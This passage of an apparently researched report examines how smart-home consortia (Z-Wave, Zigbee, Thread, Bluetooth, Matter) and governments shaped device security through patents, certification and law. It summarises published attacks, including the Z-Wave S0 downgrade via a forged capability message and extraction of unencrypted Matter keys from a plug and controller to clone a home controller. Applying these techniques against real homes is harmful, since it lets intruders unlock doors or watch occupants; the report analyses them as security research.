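Uncertainty about patents may have mattered more than the price. The ZigBee Alliance's rules barred anyone from sharing Certicom's form outside the board of directors for three years. The Alliance now posts the declarations publicly, but an engineer comparing security methods in 2005 would not have known from the specification which ones might require license fees. Zigbee Alliance's *Trademark and Logo Usage Guidelines and Terms* (2019), written for manufacturers, still stated that members did not have to disclose their patents on a specification. In such conditions,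 building only the compulsory parts is the legally cautious choice and also keeps engineering costs down. It is unknown how often lawyers influenced security decisions in this way.

Under the Thread Group's written procedure, patents could affect which designs the group chose. Before the board adopts a specification, members have 60 days to object to licensing a patent for free, or 45 days for later versions. The objecting member must name the patent, the part of the specification it affects and any terms on which it would license the patent. It cannot withhold patents on technology it contributed. A technical committee then looks for designs that avoid the patent. The board compares those with the owner's terms and chooses a feasible course that leads to "the lowest amount of costs" for members.

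The policy's stated criteria do not include security. If the disputed patent covered a strong way of pairing devices, the board could follow its policy and still replace that method with a weaker, free one. The board would also have to find the replacement technically feasible, and engineers could argue that an insecure method fails that test. The policy is not evidence that the board ever made such a substitution.

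### When the patent licence depends on the certificate

The ZigBee Alliance, now called the Connectivity Standards Alliance, also runs the Matter standard. Members that sign its *Adopter Member Agreement* (2025) promise not to sell products under the Alliance's trademarks or logos without following its certification process. The agreement makes implementing any specification voluntary. On patents, it only binds members to a separate policy, which the Alliance can revise.

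The Connectivity Standards Alliance's recruitment leaflet, *Join the Alliance and Impact the Future of the IoT*, lists "IPR protection on Certified Products" among the benefits of membership, where IPR means intellectual property rights. A lock maker that skipped certification would lose the logo, and the leaflet implies that it would lose the patent protection too. But the leaflet is an advertisement, and a patent owner in court would rely on the policy.

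The Bluetooth contract is much more explicit. Its free licence covers only the "Compliant Portions" of a product, which must follow the Bluetooth specification, pass the consortium's qualification process, stay within the licence's technical scope and satisfy a document called the Compliance Requirements. The consortium may change or add to that document, so it could ban a weak pairing method, and a new product that used that method would have no licence for its Bluetooth functions.

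Bluetooth SIG's *Do I need to be a member* explains that a company selling Bluetooth products under its own name needs to join and complete qualification whether or not it uses the trademark, because only members receive the patent licence. Even a maker of cheap speakers that doesn't care about the logo needs that licence to sell its products.

This power is limited because the licence covers the protocols and data formats that devices need to work together but excludes applications and user interfaces. A security rule about how two devices exchange keys falls within that scope. A rule about what a phone must show its owner before it accepts a new device fits less clearly, because it concerns the user interface. The consortium might still include such a rule in its requirements, but the patent threat would support it less directly.

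Under Thread's policy, members owe each other free licences only for "Compliant" products, and a product is "Compliant" only "as tested and verified" under the Thread Group's certification programme. The product has to meet all the required parts of the specification. If the manufacturer adds an optional part, the product must also meet the rules that are compulsory within that part. A manufacturer that offers a security feature marked OPTIONAL therefore has to build it properly, but one that leaves it out keeps its licence, so the patent terms give manufacturers no added reason to include the feature.

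The Z-Wave Alliance's 2020 policy gives members a free patent licence for certified products without requiring them to display the certification mark. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to pass the tests even if they have no interest in Z-Wave's marketing value.

None of these three consortia can easily enforce the condition alone, because the patents belong to the members. The Thread Group does not currently plan to develop or acquire any, according to its policy. The Bluetooth licence is between companies, and the consortium signs it on behalf of its leading members. A company that owns a relevant patent would therefore have to sue the maker of an uncertified lock. It is likely to do so when it can collect money or hold back a competitor, and a missing security check may give it neither reason. The contracts show that patent owners can sue, but not that any has done so because a product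 was insecure.

A patent condition also enforces every certification requirement, including bad ones. The Wi-Fi Protected Setup certificate required the PIN method that Viehböck broke. If a patent licence had depended on that certificate, a safer router without the PIN would have carried more legal risk than one with it.

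## Security made mandatory after launch, 2015 to 2025

When a consortium corrects a bad certification requirement, as the Wi-Fi Alliance did by making routers lock after ten wrong PINs, the correction applies only to products submitted afterward. Older products are already in people's homes, and their owners expect them to work with whatever they buy next. From 2015 to 2025, the Z-Wave Alliance and the ZigBee Alliance both tried to add strong security under those conditions.

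### What Z-Wave's new key exchange fixed

Sigma Designs developed Security 2 (S2) to replace Z-Wave's original S0 layer, which exposed the network key to anyone listening as a device joined. Sigma owned Z-Wave until it sold the business to Silicon Labs in 2018. Silicon Labs' *Z-Wave Security Whitepaper* (2018), whose first edition dates from December 2015, explains the design. According to *Z-Wave steps up on security* (Mead, 2017), Sigma wanted Alliance members to be able to get industry certifications for security systems.

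With S2, the hub and the new device agree on a secret without sending it. Each generates a private number, calculates a public number from it, and sends the public number by radio. Each then combines its private number with the other's public number to get the same secret. The white paper compares this to mixing colours, which is easy to do and hard to undo. An eavesdropper who records both public numbers cannot in practice work out the secret. The hub encrypts the network key with a temporary key derived from this secret.

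On its own, this only stops eavesdroppers. An attacker with a transmitter could pose as the hub to a door lock and as the lock to the hub, agree on a separate secret with each, and relay messages between them. To prevent this, S2 uses a code on the device's label, the first half of its public number. When a lock joins, it blanks out the first 16 bits of the public number it sends, and the owner supplies them by typing five digits or scanning a QR code. An attacker's public number won't match the lock's, so the hub stops before it sends the network key.

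Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 combinations, so a hub could try them all without anyone's input, as Silicon Labs acknowledges in the white paper. The digits, which are not secret, are there to make the owner confirm that the device joining is the one in their hand.

S2 also gives different groups of devices separate keys. Door locks and garage doors share one, ordinary sensors and lamps share another, and simple controllers that cannot check a code, such as key fobs, use a third. S2 devices can also hold the old S0 key so that they can talk to older products, but they receive it through the new exchange. An attacker who captures the S0 key can command the devices that rely on S0, but not a lock that joined with S2.

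### From option to requirement

At first, manufacturers could leave out S2 security and still get their products certified. In November 2016 the Z-Wave Alliance's board voted unanimously to require it in every product certified after 2 April 2017. In the announcement, published in Digital TV News as *Z-Wave Alliance to make S2 security mandatory for IoT device certification* (2016), executive director Mitchell Klein said that "no one can afford to sit on their hands and wait". Independent laboratories in Europe, the US and Asia, which already tested whether products worked together, would now check S2 as well.

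The rule was fairly easy to follow because one company supplied both the chips and the protocol software. Buron (2018), an engineer at Silicon Labs, writes in *Security and backwards compatibility, and how we designed Z-Wave to maintain both* that the protocol includes S2, so a company making light switches does not have to write any cryptography. S2 also needs fewer messages than S0 for each encrypted command, which saves battery. The UPnP Forum had been in a weaker position because its members' products ran on several independent software kits.

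The board did not cut off older products, and on the day the rule took effect the Alliance promised that S2 devices would work with existing ones, according to the announcement in SecurityInfoWatch (2017). In November the Alliance had said that S2 "completely removes" the risk of hacking while a device joins, but by April it had softened this to "virtually removes".

A year later, many newly certified products still lacked S2. Tierney (2018), in *Z-Shave. Exploiting Z-Wave downgrade attacks*, a report for the British security company Pen Test Partners, counted about 180 devices certified since April 2017 and found that only 48 supported S2. The same month, in the trade magazine CE Pro's *Z-Wave ‘Hack’ is Old News; ‘Vulnerability’ is Deliberate* (2018), Raoul Wijgergangs, who ran Z-Wave at Silicon Labs, put the number of certified S2 products at 155, including at least 15 hubs. The two figures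 are hard to compare because Wijgergangs may have included products certified before the deadline. Neither source explains how some 130 products were certified without S2 after the deadline. Some may have been recertified older models, but Tierney did not break the number down.

The shortage of hubs mattered most, because S2 works only when both the device and the hub support it. Tierney found four S2 hubs listed for Europe and none on sale in the UK. Samsung, a principal member of the Alliance, confirmed that its SmartThings hub did not support S2. Someone in Britain who bought a new S2 lock in 2018 would therefore probably have connected it by the old method.

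### How an attacker could bring back the old exchange

When an owner presses the button on a new device, it broadcasts a short message listing its capabilities, which the hub uses to choose between S2 and S0. The two sides do not yet share a key, so the device sends the message without encryption or proof of origin. Tierney captured the message from a Yale smart lock, deleted the byte that stands for S2, corrected the length and checksum, and sent the altered copy to the hub. The hub treated the lock as an older model and used S0. Tierney could then decrypt the network key and lock or unlock the door.

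The attacker needs an identifier from the genuine message and has to get the forgery accepted before the hub hears the original. This is possible when an owner presses the lock's button before putting the hub into joining mode, because the attacker hears the message while the hub ignores it. The successful attack on the Yale lock relied on the buttons being pressed in that order. Some devices also send the message as soon as someone inserts the battery. Jamming the genuine message partway through would work whatever the owner did, but Tierney had not yet built the equipment for that.

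Tierney used a Sigma developer tool as the hub because no S2 hub was on sale. Unlike a certified hub, the tool did not warn that the lock had joined with S0. The experiment showed that the forgery works, but it did not measure how often owners would overlook a warning.

The companies behind Z-Wave already knew about the weakness. Tierney found the phrase "S0 downgrade attack" in Z-Wave's documentation. SensePost, another security company, had also reported a fallback after a three-day test in June 2017, but rated the problem "Info" instead of "High" because the behaviour was deliberate. Silicon Labs published that report only after a journalist asked about Tierney's work. Tierney argues that the device in SensePost's test had joined with no encryption, which endangers only that device. But a leaked S0 key endangers every S0 device in the home, including those the owner adds later, and removing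 the lock does not help.

Tierney put the total number of Z-Wave chips in use at over 100 million, and the press reported millions of vulnerable devices. Most devices in use predated S2 and had no stronger security method to lose, so the attack affected only the much smaller number of S2 products then reaching homes.

### The vendor's case for compatibility

Wijgergangs told CE Pro that the Alliance's members had made a "conscious choice" to accept the weakness so that devices already in use would keep working. He argued that an attacker would have to be within 30 to 40 metres during the 20 milliseconds it takes to enrol a device. Tierney gives the range as over 100 metres and points out that a battery-powered box could wait outside a house for weeks. Because such a box could listen all the time, the short enrolment window offers little protection.

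Buron's main argument is that most homes are safer because people rarely add devices. Buron multiplies the probability of an attack by its consequence, and concedes that the consequence of a downgrade is high. But a device joins only when someone installs or moves it, so an attacker may wait years, and "a brick through the window" is easier. This argument is fair for an established household but weaker for a family that has just moved in and connects ten devices in a weekend. Buron also writes that Silicon Labs knew of no real-world attack on S0 in ten years, but recording a key by radio leaves no trace, so the company might not have known of one.

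Tierney agreed that the problem was difficult and was unsure how hubs could keep supporting S0 while enforcing S2. Dropping S0 risked creating "mountains of electronic waste".

### A warning and a setting

S2 hubs must tell the owner when a device joins using S0, and Buron says certification has always covered this notice. The notice would alert an owner who had bought an S2 lock that something was wrong. Tierney expected people to miss the notice, since many hubs can do little more than flash a light. Neither offered evidence from actual owners. An older hub gives no warning, because its software does not recognise S2.

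Silicon Labs' other remedy was a setting that makes the hub accept only S2 unless the owner allows older methods. With that setting, Tierney's forged message would lead to a refusal instead of a leaked key. In October 2018 Buron wrote that manufacturers could already build hubs this way and that the feature "will become mandatory in all controllers in the future", but he gave no date.

As of 2021, the Z-Wave Alliance apparently did not require hubs to turn off S0 joining by default. Its *Z-Wave Plus Device Type Specification* (2021) requires hubs that handle S0 to be able to add new devices with it, and its rules on S0 and S2 do not require hub makers to disable this by default. The Alliance could have put such a rule in another document. But *Consider S0 inclusion in S2 capable network insecure*, a project note for the open-source hub software Z-Wave JS, quotes a requirement that calls only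 for a warning. When a device joins by S0 and the network supports S2, the hub "MUST issue a warning message to the user".

In a SmartThings forum thread, *Schlage Connect BE469 Zwave Plus ZWAVE_S0_DOWNGRADE*, a user reported that the new app always added devices with S0, the weaker security option, by default "for maximum compatibility". The hub supported S2 by then, but the owner had to find a separate menu to use it. This is one user's account, though it fits a platform company's incentive to have every device connect on the first attempt.

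The 2021 specification also made large allowances for old hubs. A new garage-door opener had to support both S0 and S2, and had to work if it joined with S0 or with S2's highest security class. If the hub granted it only one of S2's two lower classes, it had to refuse most commands. The specification thus accepted S0, the flawed method from 2008, for a garage door but not the newer lower classes of S2, presumably because old hubs supported only S0.

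An S2-only setting would have inconvenienced owners less than the compatibility argument implies. An old sensor needs the S0 exchange only when it joins a network, so a hub could refuse new S0 devices and still communicate with those it already has. The owner would have to change the setting only to add an old device or to move the old ones to a new hub.

### How long old devices last

Suppose, with invented numbers, that owners replace a tenth of the original devices each year and that every replacement has S2. After five years, half the devices are still old. If replacements are independent, the chance that a home with ten devices has no old ones is then 0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent. After eight years it is 0.8¹⁰, about 11 per cent. After nine years, when nine devices in ten are new, it is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent, so nearly two in three of these homes still contain an old device.

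Owners often replace several devices at once, for example when they buy a new alarm system, so more homes would be entirely new than this calculation suggests. But the calculation assumes that every product on sale meets the new rule from the first day, and Tierney's count shows that some did not. Old designs also stay in production for a long time. According to Z-Wave Alliance's *Technical News*, the Alliance stopped certifying new products based on its 500-series chips on 1 January 2025, about a decade after their first release. Manufacturers may still recertify existing models, and the Alliance only recommends that they add the latest security fixes.

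Software updates do not easily solve the problem either. Z-Wave Alliance's *Z-Wave Transport-Encapsulation Command Class Specification* (2021) explains that a device which gains S2 through an update cannot switch to it automatically, because its existing connection is less trustworthy. The device must go through the S2 exchange, but it has no code on its label. So to reach either of the two higher classes, the owner must enter the hub's code on the device, which is impossible on a bulb without buttons.

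The Alliance also tried to make the secure method the easiest one. With SmartStart, described in Silicon Labs' *Introduction to Z-Wave SmartStart* (2017), a device announces itself when the owner switches it on, and the hub adds it in the background if the hub can authenticate it. The owner scans the QR code once instead of pressing buttons in the right order, which removes the mistake that Tierney exploited. From April 2022 the Alliance required SmartStart in every newly certified product. Devices without a code still have to join the old way.

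### Zigbee's install codes and negotiated keys

The ZigBee Alliance already required individual install codes for equipment connected to smart meters, and with Zigbee 3.0 it extended them to the rest of the home. Silicon Labs' *Zigbee 3.0 Security* presents the new version as a response to Zillner's attack on the published key, but the attack was probably only part of the reason. Zigbee 3.0 is based on Revision 21 of the specification, which the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Zigbee Specification* (2023) dates to 5 August 2015. Zillner presented the attack that same month, so the drafting must have begun earlier.

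Every Zigbee 3.0 device must support install codes, according to *Zigbee Install Code*, a developer guide from the chip maker STMicroelectronics. But a setting on the hub controls whether a device needs a code to join. If the setting is off, the hub accepts devices without codes and uses the published key instead. STMicroelectronics advises developers to leave the hub's default key empty, so that only devices whose codes are already stored on the hub can join.

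Zigbee 3.0 also required devices to replace the key they joined with. After joining, a device checks whether the hub follows Revision 21 or later and, if so, requests an individual key. This counters Zillner's jamming attack on devices that have to rejoin. It does not help if someone was listening when the device first joined without an install code, because the published key also protects delivery of the new one.

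Revision 23, released in March 2023, addresses this with negotiated keys, which Zigbee's documents call Dynamic Link Keys. As in S2, the hub and the new device use elliptic-curve methods to agree on a secret before the hub sends the network key. The hub can also query a new device about its capabilities before deciding whether to admit it. The Alliance had first added text on negotiated keys to its draft in September 2018, four and a half years before the specification was published.

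Key negotiation protects a device only if both the device and its hub support it. According to *Annexure*, from the chip maker NXP, when a device already on the network requests a new key, it and the hub must negotiate one if both can, instead of using the Zigbee 3.0 method. The requirement does not apply if either is too old to negotiate, and Silicon Labs notes that hubs still need the published key for backward compatibility.

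The Connectivity Standards Alliance released Zigbee 4.0 in November 2025 (Electronics360, *CSA releases Zigbee 4.0 and Suzi, a sub-Ghz IoT standard*, 2025). *Zigbee 4.0 Improves Security, Commissioning, and Efficiency* (Sikdar, 2025) lists negotiated keys among its security mechanisms. But the announcement, as quoted in IoT Business News' *CSA Unveils Zigbee 4.0 and Suzi for Next-Gen Secure IoT*, offers manufacturers "a range of optional features", so it is unclear whether every certified device must support negotiation. The Alliance also says that Zigbee 4.0 is fully backward compatible with Zigbee 3.0 and that more than a billion Zigbee devices are in use. A new hub therefore still has to be able to accept devices that cannot negotiate a key.

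### Why some of the new rules took hold

Both alliances had the most success with rules about what new devices must be able to do. A laboratory can test whether a lock supports S2 or install codes, and chip suppliers can add the feature to the software that manufacturers already use. The Z-Wave Alliance also set a date, so companies planning new products knew when the old design would no longer pass.

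They did much less about what a hub must refuse. Zigbee 3.0 left that decision to a setting on the hub, and Silicon Labs promised a stricter Z-Wave default without setting a deadline. Hub makers had little reason to act first, because they get the complaints when an old sensor won't join, while a customer whose key has leaked may never find out. A rule for new hubs with a fixed start date could have changed this without disconnecting anything already installed. Silicon Labs was in a good position to press for one in 2018, since it had already designed the setting and supplied the chips that every Z-Wave manufacturer needed.

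## Matter makes security a condition of entry, 2019 to 2026

On 18 December 2019, Amazon, Apple, Google and the Zigbee Alliance announced that they would jointly write a new royalty-free smart-home standard "with security as a fundamental design tenet" (Apple, 2019). The Zigbee Alliance later became the Connectivity Standards Alliance, and in 2021 it named the standard Matter.

The partners designed Matter to work alongside existing technologies, so a device joining by Matter's method never has to fall back on Zigbee's published key or Z-Wave's all-zero key. The Alliance could require strong security of every device from the start because there were no existing Matter devices for the requirement to break.

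### Why competing platforms joined

Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung each ran a platform with its own technical rules. A light bulb maker had to adapt its bulbs for every platform it wanted to support, and a household that mixed brands could end up with several apps and hubs. The partners said they wanted to reduce the work for manufacturers and give buyers more compatible products. Samsung's *The Connected Home Industry is Coming Together* (2019), a post for SmartThings developers, predicted that the project would do for household devices what USB had done for computer accessories.

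Matter covers how a controller (the hub or app that runs the home) communicates with a device. Each company still designs its own app and voice assistant, so the platforms could keep competing on those while all gaining more compatible devices. But they gave up some hold over their customers, since a household whose bulbs work with every platform can switch more easily.

The Zigbee Alliance brought a certification programme and a board that already included chip makers such as NXP and device makers such as IKEA.

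### Who votes on the rules

The Connectivity Standards Alliance sells four levels of membership. The fees and rights below come from its guide for prospective members, *Impact the Future of the IoT*.

| Level | Yearly fee | Fee per certified product | Say in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | $112,500, plus a joining fee | $2,000 | Board seat, final approval of standards, working-group vote |
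| Participant | $21,500 | $2,000 | Working-group vote |
| Adopter | $7,500 | $3,000 | None |
| Associate | $0 | $2,500 to rebrand a certified product, plus $500 a year | None |

Working groups write the specifications. Under the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Process and Procedures* (2021), a company earns a vote by attending two of three consecutive member meetings and at least two-thirds of the group's calls in between. Promoters' votes count even if they have not attended. A draft passes if two-thirds of the yes and no votes favour it, so if 30 companies vote yes or no, eleven can block a stricter security rule. The Alliance does not publish how each company voted, so outsiders cannot tell who opposed a rule.

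New specifications then go to the board, where each Promoter has one vote. Promoters also hold all seven voting seats on the committee that sets certification strategy, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Corporate Governance Framework* (2023, last revised March 2026). Participants elect three members of a committee that advises on procedure.

The Alliance had more than 860 members in October 2025, according to IoT Global Network's *The Connectivity Standards Alliance expands board with CableLabs as newest promoter member* (2025). A small lock maker among them would probably be an Adopter, bound by security rules it could not vote on. But ADT, a former AllSeen member, joined the board in June 2026 (Connectivity Standards Alliance, 2026).

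### How a device joins a home

*From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, 2026) describes how a Matter device, such as a smart plug, joins a home's system. When the owner first sets up a controller, it creates a root certificate for that home. The controller uses the matching private key to sign a certificate for each device it admits, so every home has its own authority over which devices belong to it.

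A QR code or number on the plug's casing or in its manual contains a passcode. After the owner scans or enters the code, the plug and the controller run a calculation that proves to each that the other has the passcode, without sending it. As in Z-Wave's S2, the calculation also gives both devices a key that an eavesdropper cannot work out, and they use this key to encrypt the rest of the process.

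The controller then checks that the plug is a genuine product. Each device leaves the factory with its own private key and an attestation certificate. Google explains to developers that the controller sends the plug a random 32-byte number. The plug returns that number in a message signed with its private key, along with a declaration that the product is certified. Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse an answer recorded from a genuine plug. According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance, the signature also covers a value derived from the encrypted channel, which ties the answer to that session.

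To check the signature, the controller follows a chain of certificates. An intermediate authority signed the plug's certificate, and a root authority signed the intermediate's. The controller keeps its own store of trusted root authorities. Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Device Attestation*, a chip maker's guide, explains that the Alliance names these authorities. The controller also looks up the product in the Distributed Compliance Ledger, a record of certified products shared across many servers.

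If all is well, the plug creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to the controller, which signs it to produce the plug's operating certificate for that home. The plug also receives the home's root certificate, so it can recognise other members of the network. From then on, the plug and the controller prove their identities to each other with these certificates and agree on new encryption keys for each session.

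The factory check requires a plug to prove that it is a certified product, but it does not require this of the controller, so anyone can build a controller.

### What certification involves and costs

A manufacturer first joins the Alliance, at least as an Adopter, or as an Associate if it only rebrands someone else's certified product. It then sends the device to an authorised laboratory. The programme had eight such laboratories when it opened in October 2022, according to Buildings' *Matter 1.0 standard, a certification program for IoT interoperability, launches* (2022), and 32 by early 2026.

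The laboratory runs a test plan that the Alliance wrote, and the tests depend on the product. For a dimmable light, STMicroelectronics' *Matter certification process* reports 77 tests of the core protocol, including software updates and device discovery, and 43 tests of specific functions such as switching, dimming and access control. The laboratory sends its report to the manufacturer and the Alliance.

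The manufacturer also submits a security declaration. Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter certification* describes it as a list of security requirements from the specification, where the developer states how far the product meets each one and briefly justifies each answer. Nordic offers its customers sample answers about its chips, but the manufacturer remains responsible for the final document. The Alliance reviews the paperwork, then adds the product to the ledger and supplies the logo and a certification file to load into the device. The Alliance says certification also brings patent protection.

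*An Analysis of Matter IoT Security Against International Standards and Regulatory Framework*, by Losty and Mandalari, puts the laboratory's fees at $10,000 to $14,000. It lists membership at $7,000, the 2023 price, which the Alliance has since raised to $7,500. With the $3,000 product fee, an Adopter now pays $20,500 to $24,500 in its first year to certify one product, not counting its own engineers' time. That comes to $2.05 to $2.45 per plug if it makes 10,000, or about two cents per plug if it makes a million.

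Other consortia also charge fees, because a Matter device must meet the rules of the network it runs on. At the 2023 prices in matter-smarthome's *Matter Certification*, a company making its first sensor for a Thread network could owe $9,600 for Bluetooth and $9,000 to the Thread Group. Manufacturers can cut these costs by using a chip supplier's certified software without changing it, which gives them a reason to leave the supplier's security settings alone, much as AllSeen's patent pledge favoured unmodified code.

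### What happens when the software changes

A certificate lasts for the product's lifetime, but the manufacturer has to certify the product again when moving its firmware to a newer version of Matter. In the ledger, Losty and Mandalari found one Orein product certified for version 1.0 and again for 1.4, and one Tapo product certified for 1.0 and again for 1.3.

Large and small members face different recertification procedures. Under the general route, which applies when a device's Matter functions change, a company repeats the full certification process. Two lighter routes cover changes such as security fixes and a move to a newer specification. In Rapid Recertification, a company tests its own product and a laboratory checks the results. In FastTrack, which the Alliance introduced in November 2024, a company keeps its test records for five years and sends two samples to the Alliance's own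 laboratory. It can send a security fix to customers as soon as the Alliance acknowledges its application.

STMicroelectronics notes that Adopters cannot use either of the lighter routes. Participant membership costs $14,000 more a year, about as much as a laboratory test. An Adopter with a single cheap product therefore saves money by leaving it on the version it was first certified with, and the certificate stays valid.

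### When a device fails the check

Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter network commissioning* explains that a controller may stop or continue setting up a device that cannot prove it is certified. A company that makes controllers can also program them to accept only products on the ledger. The controller's maker therefore decides whether an owner can add a device that fails the check.

Losty and Mandalari, of University College London, compared what the four large platforms do when a controller is offline and cannot check the ledger. All four let the device join. Apple Home, Google Home and Samsung SmartThings show a generic warning, while Amazon's Alexa shows a more specific one. A generic warning may leave the owner unable to tell a fake product from a broken internet connection, but the researchers did not test how owners understood the messages.

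Nino and colleagues at the University of Georgia report that most commercial controllers, including Google Nest and Homey Pro, let the owner override the result when a device fails the check. They consider this a flaw in the products because they read Matter as allowing only certified devices. According to Nordic, Matter permits a controller to continue after a failed check, so Google would not have broken any rule. Neither study says whether Apple, Amazon or Samsung ever refuses such a device outright.

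Some exceptions make sense because developers have to connect prototypes before certification, and Nordic's sample software comes with temporary certificates for this purpose. But a platform could limit the override to a developer mode instead of offering it to every household. Nino and colleagues want controllers to enforce the check strictly, with no override for the user.

The Z-Wave Alliance had left hub makers in a similar position by requiring a warning when a device joined with weak security. Matter's warning covers a smaller risk in one respect, because even an uncertified device joins over an encrypted channel. But the owner loses the assurance that a known manufacturer made the device and that a laboratory tested it.

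### Matter against 18 security frameworks

At a security symposium in San Diego in February 2026, Losty and Mandalari compared versions 1.0 to 1.4 of Matter with 18 laws, standards and guidelines from Britain, the European Union, the United States and international bodies. The ledger listed 3,856 certified models at the time.

This interim study covers six subjects (certification, exposed interfaces, communications, software updates, logs and key storage) and leaves ten for later. One of those ten is whether products operate securely by default, so the results bear on that question only indirectly. The study also compares documents, which shows what the rules require but not whether products comply.

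Matter's certification requires outside testing of every commercial device. Among the 18 frameworks, only the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires such testing, and only for riskier categories of product. Matter also encrypts all operational messages and limits each device to a few open network ports. Eleven of the frameworks require manufacturers to limit open ports, and a twelfth does so in part.

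Matter's update system is also strong. Manufacturers sign each update, devices check the signature, and an attacker cannot return a device to older software with known flaws. But the specification sets no minimum period for which manufacturers must supply updates, so a lock can keep its Matter certificate after its maker has stopped fixing it. Losty and Mandalari found only three frameworks that address how long updates must be supplied. They may have undercounted, because they cite one paragraph of an annex to the Cyber Resilience Act, which deals with support periods elsewhere.

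The specification also lets manufacturers choose how to protect keys and certificates inside the device, and some use special hardware, such as NXP's EdgeLock chip. Most of the frameworks call for protection of stored keys or data, and the researchers read the European standard EN 303 645 as requiring protected hardware.

Matter defines how a controller requests diagnostic logs, but not how much a device must record or how long it must keep the records. The researchers found that Google Nest shows owners very little, while the open-source hub software Home Assistant shows extensive logs. The evidence available to someone investigating a door that unlocked unexpectedly at night could therefore depend on the household's platform.

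The paper also concludes that Matter fails to define certification methods, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of authorised laboratories and compulsory testing. Its findings on update periods and storage are better supported. SCHUTZWERK (2023), a security testing company, had reached a similar view of Matter's first version, finding that several security sections leave developers free to choose an implementation. It expected small teams to lack the time to understand the consequences.

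### Keys taken from a smart plug

The freedom over key storage matters if someone can get hold of a device. Nino and colleagues assumed an attacker with a short time alone in the house, such as a holiday guest, a landlord or a controlling partner. They opened a commercial Matter smart plug without damaging it, connected a reader to its memory chip and copied the contents in about 20 minutes. Their software found the private key for the plug's operating certificate in less than five minutes because the plug stored it without encryption.

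They also examined two controllers, one open-source and one commercial. Both stored the private key of the home's root certificate unencrypted. On the commercial controller, the team reached the key through a USB port and the product's recovery function. The file containing it had the same general structure as in Matter's reference code, the shared software the Alliance publishes for developers. The researchers found several weaknesses in that code and then in commercial products, which suggests that manufacturers had copied them.

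Anyone with the root key can sign certificates that every device in the home will accept. The team copied the controller onto a small computer, and the copy could operate both existing devices and devices that joined later. The owner's app would show nothing unusual, because the copy shared the real controller's identity. The team also placed its computer between the real controller and the devices, where it could read and alter messages. This raised the average response time from 9.4 to 18.4 milliseconds, an increase too small for a person to notice. The operating certificates were valid for more than ten years by default, so a stolen one stays useful for a long time.

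The experiment used only one commercial controller, two commercial devices and some development boards in a simulated home. The team captured the open-source controller's working memory using software installed on it rather than a physical attack, but copying keys from the plug and the commercial controller did not require this. Most burglars will not carry equipment for reading a device's memory, and the danger is greatest in rented and shared homes.

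Laboratory tests that exchange messages with a device cannot show how it stores its keys. The manufacturer is supposed to report this itself in the security declaration. The Alliance could close this gap by requiring encrypted storage and having laboratories open up a sample of products, but this would make chips or tests more expensive.

Nino and colleagues also propose that devices check controllers, and that both sides repeat the check periodically. These checks would help against rogue controllers if they relied on keys an attacker could not copy. They could also shut out hobbyists and open-source projects that build their own hubs, depending on whom the Alliance agreed to certify.

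Someone who records a Matter network's traffic can still learn about its devices despite the encryption. Matter leaves the header of each message unencrypted by default, although devices may encrypt it. *Things that Matter* (2026) reports identifying the type of device from encrypted Matter traffic with at least 88 per cent accuracy. An observer could thus learn that a home has a smart lock without being able to open it.

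### Changes since version 1.4

The London comparison ends with version 1.4, from November 2024. The Connectivity Standards Alliance added cameras a year later in Matter 1.5 (*Matter 1.5 Introduces Cameras, Closures, and Enhanced Energy Management Capabilities*). With that change, a stolen controller key could expose video from inside a home whose cameras use Matter.

Version 1.4.2, from August 2025, introduced support for revocation lists, which name certificates that controllers should no longer trust. The Alliance needs a way to withdraw trust if an attacker extracts a manufacturer's signing key and makes convincing fakes. Version 1.6, from June 2026, splits the lists into smaller parts that controllers can update separately, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*. This version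 also lets several owner-approved controllers manage one shared network, so a device added through one platform appears in the others.

At the same event, the Alliance released version 1.1 of a separate Product Security programme. MacTech's *Connectivity Standards Alliance marks the latest releases of Matter and Product Security* (2026) describes it as a response to increasingly complex cybersecurity requirements worldwide.

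Publishing a new version of Matter does not change any product. The Alliance says that manufacturers and platforms will adopt features "according to their own timelines". Samsung announced a SmartThings app with support for version 1.6 in October 2026, less than four months after the release (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung announces redesigned SmartThings app with Matter 1.6 support*). A revocation list protects a household only once the company behind the household's controller has made it check the list and decided what it does with a listed device.

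## Governments set minimum rules for devices, 2018 to 2026

In autumn 2016 a program called Mirai took over several hundred thousand cameras, video recorders and home routers. It scanned the internet for devices that accepted remote logins, then tried about 60 common factory usernames and passwords, such as "admin" for both. On 21 October attackers used devices infected this way to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and many people in the United States could not reach Twitter or Netflix for hours.

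Consortium rules had little effect on the security of device logins. A specification covers what two products need to work together, which doesn't include a camera's maintenance login. A manufacturer could put the same password in every camera and still pass a Wi-Fi test. Buyers had little reason to complain, because a hijacked camera usually kept working while it was used to attack someone else's website.

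In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for device makers, which began with a rule against default passwords. That year California passed a law, effective in 2020, that lets manufacturers ship a device with a password only if the password is unique to that unit or the owner has to replace it before first use.

### A European baseline that nobody has to follow

ETSI, a formal European standards organisation, built on the British code and published EN 303 645 in June 2020. This standard for consumer devices rules out universal default passwords and asks manufacturers to accept reports of flaws and supply updates. It also covers encrypted communication, storage of sensitive data and unnecessary open interfaces.

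EN 303 645 is voluntary, and manufacturers can choose whether to have a laboratory check their products against it. Losty and Mandalari list a newer edition from 2024 and note that the government labels of Finland, Germany, Singapore and Japan generally follow the standard. The standard has had its main effect through governments that borrowed from it, such as Britain, which turned three of its provisions into law.

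### What British law requires

The regulations in *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) set security requirements for manufacturers of connectable consumer products sold in the UK. They have been in force since 29 April 2024.

A password must be unique to each unit or chosen by the user. Manufacturers cannot number passwords in sequence ("password1", "password2"), base them on public information, or derive them from a serial number without proper cryptography. The rule applies once a product has left its factory state, so a camera can still ship with a common password if the owner must replace it during set-up.

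Britain's regulations don't count cryptographic keys as passwords, and they exclude PINs for pairing over protocols outside the internet protocol suite. Zigbee's published key and Z-Wave's key of zeros therefore fall outside the ban, and the Wi-Fi Protected Setup PIN probably does too. The ban covers the kind of default password that Mirai exploited but leaves pairing methods to the consortia.

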